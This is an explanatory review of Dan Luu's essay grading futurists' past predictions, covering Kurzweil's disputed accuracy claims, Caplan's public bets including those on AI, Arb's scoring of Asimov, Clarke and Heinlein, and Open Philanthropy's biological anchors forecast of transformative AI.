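# Dan Luu on which forecasting methods worked and which failed among futurists

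## What Luu set out to test and how he graded the predictions

Futurists are known for public predictions about society and technology, usually ten or more years ahead. Many use trend extrapolation, which means extending a past growth curve into the future. For computers, the favourite curve has been Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his September 2022 essay *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the engineer Dan Luu graded old predictions by well-known futurists. He then compared these futurists with a few people he remembered as having predicted well, and asked what the two groups had done differently. He concluded that futurists who applied one or two big ideas to every subject did badly, and that people with deep knowledge of their subject did better.

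Luu recounts in *How I learned to program* that he spent a decade as an electrical engineer, mostly at a small chip company called Centaur, before he took a programming job. That experience is relevant because a large share of the predictions he graded concern computer hardware.

Luu wrote the essay because he kept reading predictions about the next 10 to 50 years by people who wanted to use them to decide what to work on. Hardly anyone who makes such predictions today has a track record, because the predicted dates have not arrived. So he examined older predictions whose dates had passed to learn which methods had worked. He planned to judge current forecasters by their methods in a later essay, but his list of posts, which runs to July 2026, does not include one.

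### Whose predictions

Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists as an independent sample but left out six of them. Stephen Hawking's predictions were too far in the future to grade. John Zerzan seemed to be advocating a different society more than predicting one, and the musician Laurie Anderson's only predictions were song lyrics that supposedly foretold the September 11 attacks. Luu could not easily find predictions in English by Thorkil Kristensen, and he did not consider Arthur Harkins and David Sears notable.

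That left eight futurists: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a director of engineering at Google; Michio Kaku, a physicist and broadcaster; Patrick Dixon, author of the business book *Futurewise*; Jacque Fresco, who expected computers and the scientific method to end scarcity; Buckminster Fuller, known for the geodesic dome; Gerard K. O'Neill, who predicted space colonies; John Naisbitt, author of *Megatrends*; and Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock*.

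All eight did badly, which left Luu with no accurate forecasters to compare them to. He therefore added people from memory: Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google; Bryan Caplan, an economist who makes public bets; and Microsoft's leaders from about 1990 to 1997, including Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold. Luu admits that his memory is not an independent source and may introduce several biases. He has a partial answer for Yegge, who kept being right after Luu first noticed him, often for the reasons Yegge had given, which a lucky streak would not explain. But Luu picked these people because they had predicted well, and he has no count of equally knowledgeable people who predicted badly.

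### The grading rule

Luu graded strictly, counting a prediction as correct only if it came true as written and by its date. He counted near misses as wrong.

Before grading, Luu dropped predictions that could not be wrong. For example, he excluded Kaku's statement in *Visions* (1997) that by 2020 it "may" be possible for anyone to keep their DNA code on a CD, because that statement is true whether or not it happens. Luu also left vague claims unscored. He marked Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009 as "undefined" because Kurzweil never specified what kind of calculation he meant. Luu did not try to settle a few other predictions. He marked one about tiny self-controlled machines as unknown to him and did not look it up because Kurzweil's score was too low for one answer to matter.

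Four of the graded items show how the rest of the rule worked:

- Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Book-sized computers existed. Luu marked the prediction false, because Kurzweil joined the sizes with "and", and all the parts of an "and" have to be true.
- Kaku expected microprocessors to cost ten cents in 2000, one cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020. They did not, so this is a miss. Kaku built many further predictions on that price, and Luu folded them into a single miss, which kept Kaku's failures down.
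- Dixon wrote in 1998 that software would always have bugs, and Luu marked this true. Dixon's reason was that new chips come out so fast that programmers must keep rewriting their code before they can fix it. Luu thinks the reason is plainly wrong and gave him the point anyway.
- Dixon also expected most households in wealthy nations to have several phone numbers by 2005. Luu concedes that one can read this as correct. He marked it false because the context shows that Dixon meant a house full of landlines.

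Luu used some judgment in grading predictions "as written". With the phone numbers, he went by the context rather than the literal words. But he passed Kurzweil's prediction that people could give their computers spoken commands by 2009 as technically true, though he thought it false in spirit. He was also inconsistent about easy predictions. Dixon predicted that the big television companies would lose prime-time viewers and that cheap online brokers would gain ground on traditional ones. Both trends had begun before the book came out, yet Luu left the first unscored as too boring and counted the second as a hit. Leaving out true predictions lowers a score, so another strict grader might well have given Dixon a slightly higher one.

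### The scores

| Forecaster | Material graded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 4/59 (7%); 7/62 (11%) if arguable items count |
| Michio Kaku | *Visions* (1997), from the start to about the middle | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998), introduction and first chapter | 8/79 (10%) |
| Steve Yegge | Nine predictions from 2004 | 4.5/9 (50%) |
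| Bryan Caplan | His public bets | 23/23 (100%), by his own count |
| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | Unscored: mostly about the far future; nothing correct so far |
| Buckminster Fuller | One interview | Unscored: too few predictions; none correct |
| Gerard K. O'Neill | *2081* and *The Technology Edge* | Unscored: mostly about 2081; nothing correct so far |
| John Naisbitt | Part of *Megatrends* | Unscored: too vague; the one concrete prediction was wrong |
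| Alvin Toffler | Part of *Future Shock* (1970) | Unscored: too vague |
| Microsoft's leaders | Internal memos | Unscored: no dates; overall vision about as accurate as Yegge's |

The percentages are rough because a few judgment calls can change them. Luu gives Kaku 3%, or 6% if one half-credited prediction gets full credit. Those figures are consistent only if Luu graded about 17 predictions and Kaku earned no other credit. Kurzweil's score rises from 7% to 11% if three arguable predictions are decided in his favor, which would put him ahead of Dixon. The futurists' ranking therefore means very little.

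Yegge's lead over the futurists is harder to explain away, even though it rests on only nine predictions. The strict rule lowered his score too, and Luu would give him 7 or 8 out of 9 under the looser standard usually applied to futurists. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, while Kurzweil often looked twenty, but Luu argues that this doesn't explain the lead because the futurists' short-range predictions also failed. Dixon's list supports him: in 1998, Dixon predicted that by 2005 travelling executives everywhere would carry satellite phones and automated phone systems would understand speech almost perfectly.

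Caplan's 23 wins are a different kind of record because he offers precise bets, usually against people who have taken an extreme position, and so seldom has to predict that anything will change. Strict dates can help a forecaster's record as well as hurt it. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and he won by a month, as the statistician Andrew Gelman remarks in a passage Luu quotes.

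Luu graded alone, knowing who had made each prediction and how things had turned out. He also didn't read several of the books in full. He started *Visions* from the beginning to avoid cherry-picking bad examples, but gave up somewhere in the middle. He only skimmed *Futurewise* after its first chapter, though he reports that the later hit rate was no better, and he stopped reading *Future Shock* once the chapters began to seem alike. He did work independently of other people's evaluations of forecasting methods, which he avoided until he had written nearly all of the essay.

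### The 86% claim

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, wrote that Kurzweil's predictions had a "stunning 86% accuracy rate" and cited a Wikipedia list in support. Luu got the 7% figure by retrieving the list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and grading the predictions himself.

The 86% comes from a different source. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) contains his grades for his own 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and counted the first two groups to get 86%. He used "essentially correct" for predictions that were still a few years from coming true. Diamandis cited the Wikipedia list as evidence for the 86%, but that list also covers other years, so the two percentages describe different sets of predictions.

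Some predictions appear in both, and Kurzweil and Luu disagree about what counts as coming true. Kurzweil predicted that displays would be built into eyeglasses by 2009. He counts a similar prediction, of displays that project images onto the eye, as true because the American military and a few companies had such devices, and he points out that he never said they would be common. Luu marks the eyeglasses prediction false. He argues that pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a handful of special uses is enough, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it.

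Kurzweil's own count has also changed. The science journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), reports that Kurzweil had earlier found 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94.4%, in his top two categories. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86% were correct and 78% were correct exactly to the year. In an undated story from AI for Good, a United Nations programme, he says 86% were correct "to the year", although the 86% he gave Fortune included predictions that came true late.

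### Late, hedged and bold predictions

Under Luu's rule, a prediction that comes true a year late scores zero, the same as one that never comes true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 interest would be rising in massively parallel neural networks and in genetic algorithms, which are programs that improve by imitating natural selection. Luu marked this false, noting that interest in neural networks took off only in 2012, after the success of an image-recognition network called AlexNet. Someone who had acted on the neural-network half of the prediction would still have been very well placed, though three years early.

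Kurzweil defends his late predictions by saying that he specified decades, not years. But he also writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he took up prediction to time his own projects. By that standard, a prediction is useful mainly for its date. Rennie makes the same point in IEEE Spectrum, where he writes that anyone who had launched a product in the 1990s that depended on Kurzweil's "cybernetic chauffeurs" could have been in trouble.

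Several of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 have since come true. Luu judged that his prediction of computers producing their own art and music was not even close in spirit by that year, but by 2026 programs that make pictures, songs and video on request are in everyday use. Luu also doubted that virtual personalities had become a primary way of using a computer. His 2026 post *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes working heavily through AI agents to which he assigns different personas, so that prediction has come true at least for him. Mixed-reality headsets can now do roughly what Kurzweil predicted for glasses, though nobody uses contact lenses for this.

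Most of Kurzweil's other missed predictions are still false. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon transistors, people still type, and humans still do most of the driving, although driverless taxis work in some cities. The predictions that came true late are mainly about AI software, where Kurzweil was right about the direction but wrong about the date. Even if ten of the misses had come true by now, counting them would raise his score to only 14 out of 59, or 24%.

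Luu refuses to score any prediction with a "may" in it, which raises a question of fairness because he also names excessive certainty as one of the futurists' common faults. The exclusion makes sense for scoring, since a prediction that something "may" happen can't be proved wrong. Stated probabilities could be checked against how often such events occur, but none of the eight futurists gave any. Kaku hedged often in *Visions*, including on self-driving cars and cures for cancer, so his 3% covers only the predictions where he sounded sure. Toffler asked his readers to imagine a "probably" before every "will". The scores alone therefore can't show that anyone was overconfident, and Luu has to base that criticism on how the futurists argued.

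Others defend Kurzweil as a bold forecaster, who can be useful even if most of his predictions are wrong. Luu accepts the principle and says a 7% success rate might not be bad if all the predictions had been as wild as unlimited life expectancy by 2011. But the correct predictions in his sample were the boring ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse, or that cochlear implants (electronic hearing devices) would be widely used in 2019, when their use had been growing slowly all along. Luu imagines one forecaster who makes 40 safe predictions and gets 7 right, and another who does the same but adds 22 wild ones that all fail. He doesn't think boldness excuses the second forecaster's lower success rate.

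Rennie came to a similar view from different predictions. Kurzweil's admirers often praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but Rennie notes in IEEE Spectrum that the French were already using almost three million terminals that way in 1987. Luu's argument still has a gap, because he sorted only the hits, not the misses, into bold and boring. The Wikipedia list also omits one of Kurzweil's best-known bold successes, his 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 2000, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. It omits bold failures too, including his prediction that life expectancy would exceed one hundred by 2019.

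## Why Luu thinks some methods failed and others worked

Luu explained the scores with case studies of how each forecaster reasoned. He didn't count how many wrong predictions each bad habit caused, and he could check the reasoning closely only on subjects he knows, mostly computing.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil believes that technology improves exponentially and that each improvement speeds up the next, so the growth rate keeps rising. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to "all of technology, indeed to any evolutionary process". He knows that a single technology often follows an S-curve, in which fast growth levels off, but he argues that some new technology will always arrive to keep the overall curve rising. He also argued in 1990 that natural resources would not limit computing, because chips need very little sand or electricity. Luu disputes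 this but doesn't blame it for Kurzweil's failed predictions, since many of the curves flattened long before resources could run short.

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil applied the law to human life. He wrote that life expectancy was growing by "almost a half a year every year" and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. From then on, life expectancy would rise faster than people aged, without limit. Luu checked the starting figure and found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.1 in groups that already lived longer, and 0.3 worldwide. The worldwide figure was high mostly because fewer people were dying unusually early, which is little evidence of how much longer the longest lives can get.

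Kurzweil's forecast depends heavily on the starting figure for the yearly gain in life expectancy. Going from half a year to a full year takes one doubling, which he expected within ten years. At the same pace, reaching a full year would take about 17 years from 0.3, 23 years from 0.2 and 33 years from 0.1. These estimates hold only if the yearly gain was growing, and Luu finds that since 1950 life expectancy had mostly risen in a straight line or more slowly. He calls this kind of error "rounding up", which means reading data as more favorable to the conclusion one wants than they are. By 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

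Kurzweil's chip forecast has a similar flaw. He plotted progress in chips on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line. He included one very old data point from before silicon chips, when progress had followed a different path, and drew a curve through all the points. The curve looks like a cubic to Luu, and the old point bends it so that it has to shoot upwards in the future. Kurzweil took the bend as evidence of faster-than-exponential growth.

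The recent data gave Kurzweil a little support. As Luu remembers it, chip companies were then racing to beat the industry's published roadmap and kept succeeding. But engineers didn't expect that to last. They also expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual speed gains, partly because power use would no longer fall in step with size and partly because wires would delay signals more. Undergraduate courses covered this at the time. Kurzweil missed it because he studied the shape of the curve rather than the engineering that produced it.

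### What a growth curve leaves out

Many of the futurists took Moore's law to mean that everything good about computers doubles every 18 months. Even for something that does grow exponentially, a small error in the doubling time ruins a long forecast. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of about 10,300 in 20 years, compared with about 1,000 if it doubles every 24 months. A six-month error in the doubling time therefore makes the 20-year forecast wrong by a factor of about ten.

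Luu thinks someone in 2000 could have made a reasonable forecast of the computers of 2022, but only as a range of outcomes that gave a lot of weight to a severe slowdown. The forecaster would have needed to know the industry's roadmaps, the reasons companies had recently departed from them, and which untested chip designs might still work. This would have been painstaking work for an outsider. Kurzweil claimed instead that the law of accelerating returns could be charted "with remarkable precision".

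A forecaster can also predict a trend correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Patrick Dixon foresaw roughly how far the cost of phone lines would fall, and concluded that homes would have many of them. But he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did, so he should have realized that people would have little use for extra landlines. He made a similar mistake about phone bills. He thought that as calls became cheaper, companies would stop recording them because the records would cost too much by comparison. But a record of who called whom takes up very little storage, and Dixon himself expected the cost of storage to collapse. Luu points out that phone companies still log calls they don't charge for.

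Some of Dixon's correct predictions have the same weakness. He correctly predicted that people would back up their data online, but his reason was that a local backup would take thousands of floppy disks. Portable disks that held 100 megabytes, about fifty times as much as a floppy, were already common. Luu concludes that when Dixon was right about computing, he was either lucky or following a broad trend that he then explained badly.

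### The other futurists

Kaku and O'Neill both thought they knew why earlier futurists had failed. Kaku blamed narrow personal viewpoints and relied on interviews with more than 150 scientists. He called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous" and, unlike most of the others, expected silicon chips to hit a limit, but he was too sure of when that would happen and that optical, molecular or DNA computers would replace them. He also expected fiber optics to outlast microprocessors because fiber optics are "quantum", although transistors depend on quantum mechanics too. O'Neill noticed that earlier writers had underestimated spaceflight, and he overcorrected, expecting many space colonies by about 2010.

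Toffler, much like Kurzweil, extrapolated trends in population, economic output and the speed of travel, but Luu says he tended to choose trends that were about to stop. Naisbitt's team tracked topics in more than two million local newspaper articles, on the theory that coverage of a new concern must displace coverage of an old one. This gave him a better sense of where trends were heading than most of the others had, but he usually stated his conclusions too vaguely to test.

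Fresco tried to predict the future from the values people would hold, which he assumed would be his own. He expected computers and psychological conditioning to remove any obstacles. Fuller reasoned by word association. Because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies, he concluded that people could be sent by radio.

### Luu's list of causes

From these cases Luu draws several common causes of error:

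- The futurists did not learn from their misses. Most of them made a great many predictions and then talked about the successes. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 hits to advertise, and hardly anyone will check the other 480.
- They had a "cocktail party" understanding of their subjects, meaning that they knew the buzzwords but not how things worked.
- They applied "big ideas", such as Moore's law or "quantum", to every subject, and did badly whether or not the idea itself was correct.
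- They were too certain, above all about exponential curves.
- They fell into what Waleed Khan, whom Luu credits with the phrase, calls "panacea thinking", the assumption that one technology can solve almost any problem. Many early futurists expected computers to end scarcity. But the United States was short of construction workers for years after the 2008 housing crash, and more computing power would not have helped.
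- They started from assumptions for which they had no evidence, as Fresco did with future values.

These habits overlap, and most of the eight futurists had several of them. Since all eight forecast badly, we can't tell from their records which habit did the most damage. O'Neill also fits the list poorly, because he wrote at length about other people's mistakes and his own forecasts were still poor.

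Luu adds that the futurists saw only the benefits of new technology. Several predicted that factories and shops would keep almost no stock because deliveries would arrive exactly when needed. None mentioned that such a system breaks easily, as many industries discovered during the pandemic.

Pessimists could fail for the same reasons. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and in 1990 he published a book with even more dire predictions. He later denied that he had ever made predictions. He too had one big idea, population growth, and was certain of it. Luu looked at the pessimists only informally and didn't score them, so Ehrlich's case illustrates Luu's explanation more than it tests it.

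### The people who predicted well

Yegge's method was casual. He had been reading about technology all year, noticed some underlying trends, and sat down in 2004 to write ten predictions with only the first one in mind. Luu attributes Yegge's success to what he already knew about software and to the information he got at Amazon and Google. Yegge mostly predicted moderate changes, and his big miss was predicting that languages based on Lisp, an old and influential programming language, would take over. After Luu reviewed the predictions and other programmers discussed them online, Yegge wrote that people had been "a little too generous with the scoring".

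Microsoft's leaders made much more ambitious predictions. The memos that impressed Luu, which became public through the legal case against the company, include Myhrvold's "Road Kill on the Information Highway" (1993) and Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" (1995). The executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs, as Windows was, and a bigger one than any operating system. They described how Microsoft could lose control of the internet as a result, and it did. They also admitted errors, such as not foreseeing that OS/2, an operating system meant to succeed Microsoft's earlier one, would fail because it lacked backward compatibility. Luu thinks they could predict in such detail because they understood how the technologies affected one another.

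Caplan doesn't need such knowledge, because he mostly bets against other people's extreme claims. A fellow blogger at Econlib would have expected him to win about 16 of his first 20 bets just by taking the more rational position, but he won all 20. If the bets were independent, someone who could expect 16 wins had at most about a 1% chance of winning all 20, so Caplan either judged better than his colleague thought or was lucky.

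Of these three, only Yegge was both an expert and modest in his claims. The Microsoft memos showed expertise but made bold claims, and Caplan is cautious but often has no special expertise in the subjects he bets on. Luu points out that Caplan's method can't predict a big change until that change is already very likely.

### Caplan's bets since 2022

When he had won 20 bets, Caplan (2020) said that dwelling on "my superior knowledge and judgment" was one of the best ways to start losing. Two of his open bets have since gone badly.

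In one bet, made in 2014, Caplan and his colleague Alex Tabarrok bet the economist Yoram Bauman that the average global temperature for 2015 to 2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000 to 2014. Bauman (2026) reports in *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* that the average for the first 11 of the 15 years is 1.01°C above the twentieth-century average. To win, Caplan needs the full 15-year average to be no more than 0.68°C above it. The next four years would have to be about 0.25°C colder than the twentieth-century average, a sudden cooling of about 1.25°C.

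Caplan was not taking the safe side of someone else's bad bet. As Bauman notes, the United Nations climate panel had projected warming of 0.2°C per decade, or 0.3°C over the 15 years between the two periods, which is six times the margin in the bet. Caplan did get good odds, risking $333 to win $1,000, so he would come out ahead on average if his chance of winning was better than 25%. In 2022, Luu already thought Caplan would probably lose.

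The other bet is about AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get A's on at least five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. He argued from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. In *AI Bet!* (2023), he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He did not discuss how the AI worked or how fast it was improving.

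Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which earned it an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) that "Base rates have clearly failed me", but he refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He then gave GPT-4 an exam for a new course, which it could not have seen in its training data. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) that it got the top score. That summer he wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023) that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". The bet formally runs until 2029, but Caplan has all but lost it.

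A reader who commented under the original post had pointed out that someone who always answers "no" will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world. Two losses would still leave Caplan with 23 wins out of 25, but both would be on large changes that were already under way, where a forecast would have been most useful.

He has kept betting against AI. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wagered $2,000 against Barnett's $500 that world output will not grow by 30% in any single year before 2043, with both stakes invested in the stock market until the bet ends. He expects bottlenecks such as building permits to limit growth. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he wagered $5,000 against $1,000 that output will neither quadruple nor halve from its 2024 level by the end of 2044. Neither bet will provide much evidence for years.

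Caplan has also bet that AI will not end the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone, took the other side in 2017. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250 and gets back $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still alive on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. A win would add little to Caplan's record, because no one would be alive to record a loss.

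Some evidence about Caplan comes from outside his own list of bets. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database that uses AI to collect and score tens of thousands of public predictions. It ranked Tabarrok first among individuals. Caplan was more accurate but had made fewer predictions, and the ranking rewards both accuracy and the number of predictions. Tabarrok advises treating the numbers with caution, because some of the "predictions" seem to be comments on current events.

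### How fair the comparison is

Luu's handpicked group of good predictors leaves out the experts who were wrong, but he mentions one elsewhere in the essay. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share. Luu says Ballmer had information as good as Microsoft's leaders had a decade earlier. Ballmer had been one of those leaders. The company looks prescient partly because Luu's sample stops at 1997.

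Good information still helps. Luu writes that when he joined Google in 2013, trends that had been hard to see from outside, such as the shift to mobile phones, looked fairly obvious from inside. He believes Google's data should have made that shift obvious by 2010, but he wasn't there then, so this part of his argument relies on hindsight. He also mentions a competitor that had the same information as Google but failed for years at deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

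The scoring also favored the good predictors. The Microsoft memos gave no dates for their predictions, so Luu couldn't score them under his strict rule, but he gave their general vision a lenient rating about as high as Yegge's. He gave no futurist a lenient score, although he says Dixon and Naisbitt were better on the big picture than the rest. A lenient score probably wouldn't have changed much for Kurzweil. Luu does consider Kurzweil's overall vision, which included a cure for paraplegia by 2010, unlimited life expectancy by 2011 and nanotube computers by 2019, and it describes a very different world from the real one.

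Yegge had a shorter horizon, and both he and the Microsoft executives had the easier task of writing about their own industry, which Microsoft could partly steer. Kurzweil and Dixon wrote about medicine, schools, roads and much else. A fairer test would compare forecasters within their own specialties, which for Kurzweil include speech recognition. He developed commercial speech recognition systems that are used around the world, according to IEEE Spectrum. In 1982 he founded a company to build a voice-activated typewriter, and he predicted one by 1985. Luu marks this false and says that speech recognition became usable for dictation only around 2013, and even then with major corrections. Kurzweil also expected people to create most text by speech in 2009. He understood this technology far better than a cocktail party guest would, so ignorance can't explain these misses, but his faith in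 accelerating progress or an inventor's optimism about his own product might.

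## What other graders found, and the dispute over AI forecasts

In the summer of 2022, shortly before Luu published his essay, Holden Karnofsky argued that futurists had a better record than their reputation suggests. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. He was answering a common objection to his views about AI, that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. For evidence, he commissioned the research firm Arb to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

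### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for being right about it. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up who they were and chose them. Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their nonfiction, 475 files of books, essays and interviews. Nearly all the predictions it found were for at least 30 years ahead. Arb also offered readers $5 for each entry they got it to correct.

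According to Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Arb gave a prediction two points if it was unambiguously right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb also rated how difficult the predictions were, from those stating what everyone already knew to those with no trend behind them.

Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. Gavin Leech concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky agreed but thought the percentages hid large differences in quality. He found Asimov's hits detailed and far from obvious, and Clarke's less impressive. Some of Heinlein's hits were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking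 for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered the disease.

Luu's first objection is that Karnofsky left Arb's whole middle category out of the percentages. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous predictions and count near misses as misses. Suppose a writer made 100 predictions, of which 35 were right, 35 wrong, 20 near misses and 10 ambiguous. The writer would score 50% by Karnofsky's method and 39% by Luu's. Luu says that counting near misses as misses lowers the three writers' scores substantially but still leaves them well ahead of the futurists he graded himself.

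He also thinks Arb was too generous about what counts as a prediction. Arb scored as "unambiguously right" a passage saying that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. It gave the same score to a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sports less interesting. Arb warned that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a date and a measurable result. Luu therefore argues that the scores can't be compared with those of people who make precise forecasts, such as Caplan and Karnofsky himself.

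Both objections seem right, and they make the gap between the novelists and Luu's futurists hard to interpret. The novelists may have been better forecasters, or they may just have written more passages that a friendly grader could mark correct. Nobody has graded both groups by the same rule, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Spicer tested a small part of Arb's work by having OpenAI's o1 language model extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Ten predictions were on both lists, and seven of those got the same score. That is decent agreement for such a subjective task, but it isn't fully independent, because Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its generally harsher scores closer to Arb's.

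Karnofsky looked for other gradings of futurists and found few. Two studies reported overall accuracy of 76% and 37%, but he drew few conclusions from them because an accuracy rate means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were.

### Four ways to count Kurzweil's hits

Karnofsky also cited two gradings of Kurzweil that Stuart Armstrong organized on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Both used predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. In the first, volunteers judged his predictions for 2009 and found about half of them right, far below the 86% that Kurzweil gave himself for the same year. Luu thinks too few people rated enough of the predictions for this grading to be worth much. Armstrong rated all 172, one other person rated 68%, and nobody else rated even half.

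The second grading, of predictions for 2019, was much larger. Armstrong split the predictions into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". He got 3,078 ratings from 34 people. They unanimously judged five of the predictions false, all of them about virtual reality or realistic projections of people. The prediction they rated truest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but databases would still record almost everything they did.

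How many of the 105 came true depends on how one combines the ratings. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and rounded to the nearest whole number. A forum member who disagreed with him worked out the alternatives:

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions that pass |
|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 of 105 (3%) |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 of 105 (6%) |
| Most common rating is "true" | 14 of 105 (13%) |

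Karnofsky used a fourth figure, 12%, the share of all individual ratings that were "true". Luu calls this number nonsensical because it measures votes rather than predictions. Suppose ten volunteers rate ten predictions. If all ten call the first prediction true and the rest false, then 10% of the votes are "true" and so are 10% of the predictions. If each prediction instead gets one "true" vote, the share of votes is still 10%, but the group has rejected every prediction.

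Luu adds that volunteers skipped predictions as they pleased, which could distort the total further, but this had little effect here. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 rated everything, and Armstrong got the same result to two significant figures after removing the four who had left gaps. The forum member removed nine people, and none of the counts in the table changed.

But Luu's method is harsh, because a few dissenters can make a prediction fail. If 29 of 34 people rate a prediction "true" and five rate it "false", the average is 1.59, and the prediction fails. Something like this happened to Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants. The most common rating was "true", but enough people disagreed to raise the average to about 2.5. Luu counted a similar prediction as a hit. The median or the most common rating is a fairer summary of what the volunteers thought.

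Luu also distrusts the volunteers, because he has seen popular comments on LessWrong and similar forums that he considers obviously wrong. His critics replied that his example from LessWrong, a comment on why so few cars have six doors, had only five votes and might well be correct. They also pointed out that nearly half of the volunteers had given their names, so anyone could judge them by their other writing.

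Few of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 came true under any of the grading rules. Karnofsky got a milder result by adding the "weakly true" votes to the "true" ones, but even then about 24% of the votes favored Kurzweil and 65% went against him. Karnofsky described Kurzweil's record over both gradings as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", which is generous for the 2019 predictions.

### Why the old predictions mattered for AI

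Karnofsky wanted to know whether people should believe forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His three novelists had guessed casually, without giving probabilities or weighing much evidence, and had still been right a third to half of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff had spent thousands of hours on reports on transformative AI that set out arguments and counterarguments, and they had practiced giving probabilities that match how often their predictions come true. Karnofsky concluded that their forecasts deserved more trust than the novelists' did. He thought that even forecasts only as good as Asimov's would be reason enough to take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century in history.

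That last step is weak because Asimov's 50% is an average over many assorted predictions, some of them easy. So it isn't the chance that any one prediction is right, least of all one as extreme as Karnofsky's.

Luu thinks Karnofsky made the futurists' record look better than it was, and he doubts that the new forecasters' methods are much of an improvement. Stating probabilities goes with accuracy only when the probabilities come from understanding the data, and attaching one to a misreading of the data doesn't improve the forecast. Luu also notices that Karnofsky's mistakes nearly all favor the conclusion Karnofsky wants, a habit he calls "rounding up" in Kurzweil. As a further example, he reports that Karnofsky's list of drawbacks left out a major concern that the blogger nostalgebraist found in another Open Philanthropy report.

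There is some evidence that the foundation as a whole wasn't promoting a single forecast. In a later discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a participant with some inside knowledge recalled that only one of its reports put transformative AI about 30 years away, while another put it significantly later and a third significantly sooner.

### The biological anchors report

The report that forecast human-level AI in about 30 years became Luu's main example. Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* that in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when such AI would arrive. She started from the amount of computation needed to train it. Nobody knew this amount, so she based several guesses on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, or all the computation in animal brains over evolution. She averaged these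 guesses, the "anchors" of the report's name, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

Cotra then estimated how fast the available computation would grow, based on how much companies would spend, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. The forecast date is when the available computation reaches the required amount. Karnofsky summarized the result as a probability of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

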